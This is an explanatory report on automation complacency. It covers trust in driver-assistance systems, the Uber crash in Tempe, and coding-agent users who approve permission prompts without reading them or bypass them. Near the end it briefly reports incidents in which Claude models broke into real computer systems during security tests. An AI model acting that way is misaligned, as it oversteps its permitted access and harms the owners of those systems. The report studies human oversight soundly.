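Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, tracked how people's trust changed from one event to the next, which neither the Volvo study nor the Tesla study did. The 239 participants watched a recorded simulator drive on their own computers. In the recording, an automated car passed through ten intersections. Participants rated their trust after each one and could press the space bar to show that they wanted to take over.

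When the car worked well, it began to brake smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line, but when it worked badly, it braked hard within the last 25 metres. In one version, it braked late at the sixth and tenth intersections. Average trust started fairly high and rose over the first five intersections, then fell sharply at the sixth. It rose more slowly over the next three, and the late stop at the tenth reduced it much less than the first had.

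The same sequence appeared in the life-support experiment, although here the late braking did no harm and the viewers were in no danger. The presence of pedestrians may also explain the slow recovery. There were pedestrians at the two intersections right after the first late stop but at none of the four before it, and trust was related to their presence. Liu and colleagues saw similar trends in other versions of the drive.

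They also classed 102 of the viewers as "confident" and 36 as "skeptical". The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster after a late stop. If real drivers differ in the same way, skeptical ones may switch the system off after a bad experience, and most of the later data would then come from more trusting drivers.

### Whether inattentive drivers miss hazards

Laboratory experiments on complacency measure how many failures people miss. Field studies that lend out a few cars for four weeks at a time produce too few dangerous failures to measure this, so they mostly record where drivers look and what they do with their hands. Looking away doesn't necessarily mean missing failures, because a driver who does so at quiet moments might still catch everything important.

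*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 MIT paper, supports this more reassuring view. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and concluded that drivers stayed vigilant enough to supervise the system. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the website Slashdot, drivers did not miss or respond slowly to any of these situations.

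But the researchers looked for tricky situations only where Autopilot had disengaged. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car got past it anyway, Autopilot stayed on and the case was left out of the sample. The result therefore shows that drivers who took over usually did so in time, but not how often drivers failed to notice that they should take over. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* also argues that the study fell well short of proving safety concerns unfounded.

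In later MIT research on 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off, they had looked away from the road more while it was on, InsideEVs reports. Reagan and colleagues cite a more direct test by Schwarz and colleagues. In that test, drivers turned to other tasks despite instructions to stay vigilant, and then did not recover from an unexpected failure.

Fatal crashes have involved both Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise (Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert, 2025). Investigators of such crashes have repeatedly found inattentive drivers, but they cannot tell from crashes how many inattentive drivers avoid crashing. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than without it.

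### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to do all the driving on set routes while an employee in the driver's seat watched for mistakes. The employee's job was much like a driver's job when using Pilot Assist, although Uber's system was designed to do more.

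The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses camera footage and phone records to reconstruct what the operator was doing before the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened.

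The operator looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

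About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Its only alert about the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact. This fits the laboratory evidence that people often overlook failures that look like normal operation.

She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over the preceding year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. An operator could easily have concluded that the car rarely made dangerous mistakes, although Uber was still developing the system and expected it to fail sometimes.

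The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it named were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

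A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera faced the operator, but managers did not check the footage often, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

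Visual Expert, a website, criticizes the NTSB for blaming the operator when the agency's own findings pointed to Uber. The operator chose to stream a show, so this was more than a case of attention drifting unnoticed. But the other 18 violations suggest that Uber could have expected operators to make such choices. Uber relied on operators to stay constantly vigilant, yet it removed the second person who might have noticed when they didn't.

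### Boredom, product names and choice of drivers

Boredom, as well as growing trust, may lead drivers to pay less attention. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people take up other activities partly to stay alert when driving is dull, and automation leaves them with less to do. Boredom and trust can also combine, since a bored driver who trusts the system wants something else to do and feels safe doing it. The field studies cannot separate the two because the system's novelty wears off over the same weeks in which trust may be growing.

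The type of road also seems to matter. Reagan and colleagues describe research by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks of driving with partial automation. Supervising the system became less demanding with experience, but only on a simple stretch of highway. Even after six weeks, the drivers' mental workload was higher with automation than without it, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in effort.

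Names such as "Autopilot" may lead some people to expect a car that drives itself. A misleading name could raise distraction from the first day, but it does not readily explain a change over the following weeks. It also cannot explain much of the Volvo result, because "Pilot Assist" is a more modest name and the early and middle groups had received training that stressed the system's limits.

Confident people may be more likely to buy a car with partial automation, which makes studies of owners hard to interpret. Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), and some described complacency and misuse. The IIHS and MIT researchers partly avoided this problem by lending cars to people who mostly had little or no experience with such systems, although all had volunteered.

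Drivers in those studies still chose when to use the automation. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich might turn on Pilot Assist first, which would raise distraction with Pilot Assist even if they ate no more often than before. The middle group's results fit this explanation. Its drivers' distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, but their total distraction, with and without automation, fell slightly from about 12% of highway driving to 11%. In the early group, total distraction rose from about 11% to 17%, but mostly because people became more distracted when driving by hand.

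Moving a task to a time when the car can help might be sensible if the help makes up for the driver's inattention. The late group is more worrying because its members used Pilot Assist for about a third of their driving and were distracted about twice as often with it as without it.

Drivers also used automation less in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some cautious drivers tried it and stopped using it, which would have made the remaining users look more complacent as a group even if no individual had changed. Following each driver, with enough hours of use before and after, would show how much of the change comes from people who stopped using automation.

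### What driver monitoring can change

Weak driver monitoring probably explains much of the form that inattention takes. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024 and found only one "acceptable" (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). With the steering sensor in the 2020 cars, about half of Autopilot's reminders came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and a bored driver could silence one by nudging the wheel with a knee.

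In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), IIHS president David Harkey argues that if drivers learn from a system that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel. The Volvo results are consistent with this. In the last two weeks, hands-off periods averaged about 4 seconds in the late group, which drove after the steering warnings were updated, compared with 11 in the early group. But drivers in the late group were distracted a third of the time. Reagan and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the driver's head or eyes as well as the wheel.

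Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Some systems let them make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, not how they drove, and the difference may arise because careful drivers prefer cars that let them steer.

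Carmakers already change their systems through software updates, so they could test these designs properly. They could send different reminder settings to randomly chosen cars of the same model and use cabin cameras to compare how drivers' attention changed over a year. Random assignment would remove the differences in drivers, training and roads that make the three Volvo groups hard to compare.

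## What users of coding agents stop checking as they gain experience

Companies that run coding agents have records of far more use than the field studies of driver assistance could collect. A *coding agent* is an AI system that carries out requests written in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, by reading files, editing code and running commands on the user's computer. The AI company Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

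### How a coding agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly. The agent opens a dozen files, changes two, installs a testing tool and runs it. Before a step that could change something, it stops and shows a *permission prompt*, which displays the command and lets the developer allow or refuse it. A long session can produce hundreds of these prompts.

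A developer who tires of approval requests can permanently allow a type of command, or turn on auto-approve so that the agent acts without asking. The developer can also interrupt the agent at any time and inspect the code once it has finished.

A participant in the engine-monitoring task could miss a failure by looking at another window. Users of a coding agent can't miss a permission prompt this way, because the agent waits for their response, but they can click "allow" without reading the command. They can also extend the agent's authority whenever they like, whereas in most of the laboratory studies the experimenters decided what the automation could do.

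### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users used full auto-approve more often. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

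More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests they may also have learned when to step in.

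The interruption rate leaves out refusals at permission prompts, so it does not show whether experienced users object to more of what the agent does. Part of the rise could come from users interrupting the agent instead of refusing permission. Suppose users interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in other sessions, regardless of experience. If auto-approved sessions grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though users have not become more watchful in either kind of session.

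Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, said of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate of interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still left about ten turns in eleven uninterrupted. These figures don't show how many errors users missed, and the MIT study of Autopilot disengagements didn't show how many drivers missed either.

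The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth reflects a few ambitious uses and is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

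### Whether users watch the agent instead

Anthropic's interpretation depends on experienced users paying attention while the agent works, which interviews only partly support. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven had switched to other work while waiting, so at least nine had done both. Seven had turned to their phone or social media.

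Watching the agent work was sometimes useful. One person noticed that it was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But the interviewees mostly found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow and felt that watching wasted time. One often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, could not judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

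Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely monitored agents in real time. They reviewed the finished work and relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave agents small, short tasks. Developers have more reason to check on an agent that runs for 45 minutes, but they also have more time to get absorbed in something else.

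Survey answers suggest more active supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, 52% said they checked the result at the end, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers and may supervise differently from task to task. They may also overestimate how much they supervise.

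Pu and colleagues built a side panel to make waiting for the agent more useful. It listed decisions the agent had made and ideas worth exploring, and 16 people worked with and without it. With the panel, participants spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they reported a higher mental workload. This suggests that people drift away partly because they have nothing useful to do, as bored drivers may.

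### Who stays, better agents and tiresome prompts

The rise in auto-approval could also come from a change in who is using the agent. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start.

The average auto-approval rate could rise with experience even if no one changed their behaviour. Suppose two-thirds of new users' sessions belong to cautious people who auto-approve 10% of the time, and the rest to enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of the time. The average is 20%. If the cautious people stop using the agent before session 750, the average rises to 40%. Anthropic could test for this effect by plotting the early sessions of only those people who later reached session 750.

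When a coding agent proposes a change to a public software project, a human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 reviewers over time, analyzing 11,429 reviews by people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments per review.

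About half of the reviewers became more approving of agent-written code and 28% became less so. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell between January and June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

These reviewers may still have had good reason to approve more. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. They argue that the drop in comments points to habit, because reviewers whose trust was rational would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is weak because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and, as Moray and Inagaki pointed out, checking a more reliable source less often can be sensible.

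Better agents could explain some of the change in Claude Code too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic notes that the longest runs lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that model capability was not the only cause. But the company also says it improves the product daily, which could produce a smooth rise even if users' attitudes stayed the same.

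Users may also stop checking because prompts irritate them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

Some users may turn on auto-approve because they trust the agent, and others because the prompts irritate them. If a company halved the number of prompts without improving the agent, irritated users would have less reason to turn on auto-approve, while trusting users would keep using it as before. A visible failure should affect trusting users more, since irritated users never based their choice on the agent's record.

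Both motives are probably common. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% said they supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably several times. Salerno and colleagues warn companies against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline.

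### Single commands and whole plans

Users stop checking some things faster than others. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's inference that many users click by reflex. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of commands. Judging how well users review requires knowing whether the 3% they refused included the dangerous commands.

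The difference between commands and plans is more informative. Someone who rejects 39% of an agent's plans does not trust its judgement blindly. A plan is also easier to assess, because the user knows what they wanted and can compare it with a description in plain language. A command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine even though the script could contain any code.

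Leaving some commands unread can be reasonable. Suppose reading a command properly takes five seconds, and one command in 10,000 would destroy an eight-hour day's work, or 28,800 seconds. Leaving a command unread then loses about three seconds on average, less than the time needed to read it. If the damage would take a 40-hour week to repair, the expected loss rises to about 14 seconds and reading is worthwhile. How much a user should check therefore depends heavily on the worst that a command could do, and a user who has seen only harmless commands has little evidence about that.

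Salerno and colleagues found that people report checking more carefully when the stakes are higher. In their survey, 77% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. This selective checking works only if dangerous commands look different from routine ones.

By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule in their settings files that let some commands run without a prompt. Around 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules such as allowing anything run through Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing every command because a Python program can do almost anything. Some of these users may have thought they were granting one narrow permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

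### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

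Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

This decline resembles the one in Molloy and Parasuraman's engine-monitoring experiment, where busy participants were more likely to miss a single failure late in the session. Habituation within the session can explain only part of the result, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have already had the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, or they may never have considered prompts worth reading.

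The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code. A destructive command wouldn't have harmed them, and refusing it might only have delayed the task. Many developers are deliberately less careful in such conditions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. People might therefore catch more dangerous commands in their own projects. But they might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and because real mistakes are often harder to recognize than a clearly dangerous command.

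Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random, so the fall from 17% to 5% may not show that individual testers became less careful. If the prompt appeared after a fixed amount of time, for example, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts before it, and they would probably also have been the least likely to read it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning each tester to see the dangerous command as, say, the fifth, twentieth or sixtieth prompt.

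Anthropic also had an interest in a low human catch rate, which supported its decision to replace most prompts with automated approval. The post that reports the experiment explains that decision and promotes longer autonomous work, which the company sells. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but other researchers' surveys and interviews make it plausible that many people approve prompts without reading them.

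People can do much better in other conditions. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. When participants had to approve each action, they blocked 142 of the 238 such actions, or about 60%.

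These results don't show that programmers are worse supervisors than other people. Yan's participants had supervision as their main task, read a description of each action and had just judged similar examples. More than one in three of the actions they saw were unwanted, whereas the testers saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts. People in the engine-monitoring experiments likewise caught nearly all failures when they had no other task.

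Yan also tested whether people did better with fewer prompts by having another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants mostly chose "ask" and then approved the action when the prompt appeared. Eleven prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue in long coding sessions. But it counts against the idea that people will read prompts carefully as long as there are not too many.

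### What people produce when they delegate more

Approving commands without reading them would matter less if people caught the mistakes in the finished work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals spend 30 minutes using a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a data-science job application. The data did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions.

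Without guidance, the agent invented substitute labels for who had left, then predicted those labels from the same data it had used to create them. For example, it might count people with few meetings as leavers and then use the number of meetings to predict who left. Such a model appears more than 90% accurate but doesn't help predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it.

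Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. How closely they directed the agent correlated at −.59 with how much they completed and at .73 with how well they understood it. One designer sent only two messages and submitted everything the task required, but could answer none of the questions about how the model worked.

Ma and colleagues also say that heavy delegators were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence is weaker. Participants who began by pasting the instructions into the agent scored 51% for validity, compared with 65% for those who first explored the data and divided up the problem. The groups were small, and a related comparison of people with high and low understanding found no statistically significant difference in validity. The participants who explored first had also completed only 18% of the task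 on average, and someone who never trains a model cannot make this mistake.

Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result, with a correlation of .68, but experts did not grade their work higher. Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved.

Even some experts chose not to check the agents' code. One experienced data scientist gave the whole job to several agents, explaining, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He said he usually worked this way.

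Dissanayake and colleagues separated programming skill from experience with agents in their experiment with hidden programming defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but frequent users showed no sign of having learned to spot an agent's mistakes.

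Most participants still checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 tasks, though, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. When they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

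A developer can therefore test an agent's work for months and feel thorough without ever testing the assumption that is wrong. Larger assignments would make this harder to avoid. In a survey reported in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), nearly all heavy users of agents were comfortable delegating substantial coding tasks and much more of the decision-making than non-users were. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether using agents made the heavy users more willing to delegate.

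### When the company changes the default

Until August 2026, individuals usually had to change a setting to let Claude Code act without asking. From 14 August, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now reviews each action in place of the user and can block it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

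People who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and large business customers initially had to opt in. Among all users, 62% had already bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command at least once. But the change also applied to people who had never chosen to give the agent any authority.

Parasuraman and Riley call careless automation "abuse", which seems too harsh a term for this decision, since Anthropic tested the change first and found that people were reviewing prompts badly. But its published results cover safety and output, not how well people supervise an agent once the prompts are gone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They now have to remember to do so without a prompt, which puts them in much the same position as the participants watching the engine gauges.

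The new default also makes it harder to use people's settings as a measure of trust. In the February data, users had to choose auto-approval, though they might have done so out of irritation. Someone who first opened Claude Code in September 2026 could let it work without approval prompts from the first session, before forming any opinion of it. The number of people who switch back to manual approval, and whether they do so after a failure, would now reveal more about trust.

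## How fast people would extend authority to a consistently excellent AI

The experiments on trust lasted minutes or hours, the car studies about a month, and the longest records from coding agents about a year. Almost none of them involved a system that never failed. A forecast for a consistently excellent AI therefore has to extrapolate from short studies of less reliable systems. Some of its steps rest on measurements, others extend those measurements to untested systems, and a few are guesses.

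### Three speeds

Suppose a bookkeeper's firm starts using an AI agent to enter invoices, match payments and answer suppliers. The agent does 20 tasks a day, and every result the bookkeeper looks at is right.

Trust ratings would probably rise fastest. People who sorted drinking glasses with a perfect monitor gave it their highest ratings after 13 glasses. The bookkeeper might reach that point in tens of tasks, or a few days, but this is an extrapolation. People have more to be unsure about with an agent that does several kinds of work than with a glass monitor, and under the Beta model of trust it could take anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred successes, depending on the weights.

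People start checking automation less within a single session or over some weeks. Participants in the engine-monitoring task were already missing more failures than the comparison group in their second ten-minute block, and new Tesla drivers spent a month learning how long they could keep their hands off the wheel. Because these measurements are of people watching gauges and roads, expecting the same of someone reading invoices is an extrapolation. It is a fairly safe one, given the testers who missed a planted dangerous command.

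Formal permission grows most slowly when users have to grant it themselves. Claude Code users who had completed about 750 sessions used full auto-approve roughly twice as often as newcomers. At five sessions per working day, the bookkeeper would take about seven months to reach 750 sessions. These figures compare different people, so using them to describe how one person changes over time is an extrapolation.

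Permissions can also expand overnight, as they did when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default. In December 2026, OpenAI widened access to Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are on by default for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organizations, so an employee may have access to an agent before it has done any task for them.

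These speeds suggest that the bookkeeper would trust the agent within days, stop reading most of its routine work within a month or two, and let it act without approval within a year, unless a new default allowed that sooner. The trust estimate has the most evidence. The permission estimate is close to a guess, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while a bookkeeper can't easily get a payment back.

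### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of its tasks, and that failures are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

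*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, as in the earlier example of a controller with 300 clean batches.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | What people did after about that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Received an agent that a new default had already switched on |
| 13 | 21% | Gave a perfect monitor their highest ratings |
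| 50 | 5.8% | Refused about one planted dangerous command in 20 |
| 750 | 0.4% | Used full auto-approve in over 40% of sessions |

The bounds for 13 and 50 tasks come from the exact equation because the shortcut gives slightly high values for short records. The 0.4% bound for 750 sessions assumes that none of them failed, but Claude Code's users had seen plenty of failures.

The upper bound on an agent's error rate is the highest rate that its record plausibly allows, and the true rate may be far lower. A bookkeeper who uses the agent may also know that thousands of other firms use it without trouble. But someone who has only their own 13 good results and treats the agent as nearly perfect has gone well beyond the evidence. Permission that users themselves grant comes later, so it rests on a longer record.

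Only the tasks someone has checked count toward the agent's record. Suppose the bookkeeper checks all of the first 100 tasks and one in ten of the next 200. Nothing seems wrong with any of the 300, but the bookkeeper has seen only 120 results, so the bound is 2.5% instead of 1%. People who check less collect evidence more slowly, but their confidence may grow just as fast.

A first failure in 300 checked tasks raises the upper bound on the agent's failure rate only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If the agent has not changed, such a small increase is a poor reason to stop letting it handle invoices.

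The rule also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, but extending an agent's authority tends to give it different tasks. For example, an agent that has entered 3,000 invoices correctly has no track record of paying them.

### Failures too rare to observe

A 1% bound on the failure rate may be good enough for typing errors, but serious failures require a much lower one. After 3,000 clean tasks, the agent might still fail once in 1,000. If its worst failure costs $50 to fix, the expected loss is at most 5 cents a task. If the worst failure is sending $500,000 to a fraudster, the expected loss could be as high as $500 a task, and reading every payment would cost far less than that.

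Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to show that a computer met a common airliner requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

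They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion, about 114,000 years.

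A more confident observer also gains little from testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a system with a median time to first failure of a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, that person must essentially believe it does before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults also gets slower, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In test data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new period of failure-free operation after each repair. AI companies replace whole models every few months, and it is unclear how much of the old model's record should count for the new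 one.

Littlewood and Strigini give a rough estimate for products made by the same method. If *n* earlier products all met a requirement and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five models met the requirement, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%. The formula probably overestimates the chance for a new model, because it assumes that each product is equally representative of the method, and a new model is often more capable than its predecessors.

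A company can bound the failure rate much more tightly by pooling its users' records. If a million people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, one day without failures would bring the upper bound down to three failures in ten million tasks. This is the best reply to the argument from ultra-reliable software, and it is strong for failures that someone is sure to notice.

A good track record is weaker evidence about failures that nobody notices. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the basic argument of their 1993 paper but observed that cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence is then limited by how reliably the test setup recognizes failures. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into the 1993 paper, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

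Anthropic ran into this difficulty in 2026 when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, which the company did not find until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

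Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and the first three incidents came from 141,000 security tests in which Anthropic believed access was possible, a rate of one in 47,000. A model cannot break into an outside system during a test without internet access, so including such tests in the total lowers the incident rate but adds no information.

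### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Regulators have extended authority to machines in stages before. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines, but as late as 1980 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flatly opposed letting twins fly long routes over water.

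The FAA changed its position in 1985 and allowed flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes, at first only after a year of trouble-free flying at 120. From February 2007, airlines could go beyond 180. For more than two decades, the FAA had governed these flights through advisory circulars, policy letters and draft policies (AeroSafety World, 2007). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) replaced them with regulations on design, operation and maintenance.

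Twin-engine airliners were once limited to routes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport. Regulators took 32 years to raise that limit to 120 minutes, three more to raise it to 180, and another 19 to go beyond 180. Airlines must still apply for permission to fly a twin on any route with a point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, and FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains how. Regulators can shorten the permitted distance or suspend permission if engines start to fail too often.

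The engine records were informative because regulators counted a failure that was fairly common and usually harmless. For 180-minute flights, an engine type must average less than one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. A fleet of 50 twin-engine planes flying 3,000 hours a year each would log 300,000 engine hours, so an engine type at the limit would produce about six shutdowns a year, enough for a regulator to notice a bad engine before it causes a crash.

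The danger was losing both engines, which happens far too rarely to estimate by counting cases. If one engine stops three hours from land, the chance that the other stops on the way is 3 in 50,000. Multiplying this by the chance that either engine stops in the first place gives about two double failures in a billion flight hours. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or a mechanic making the same mistake on each engine could stop both.

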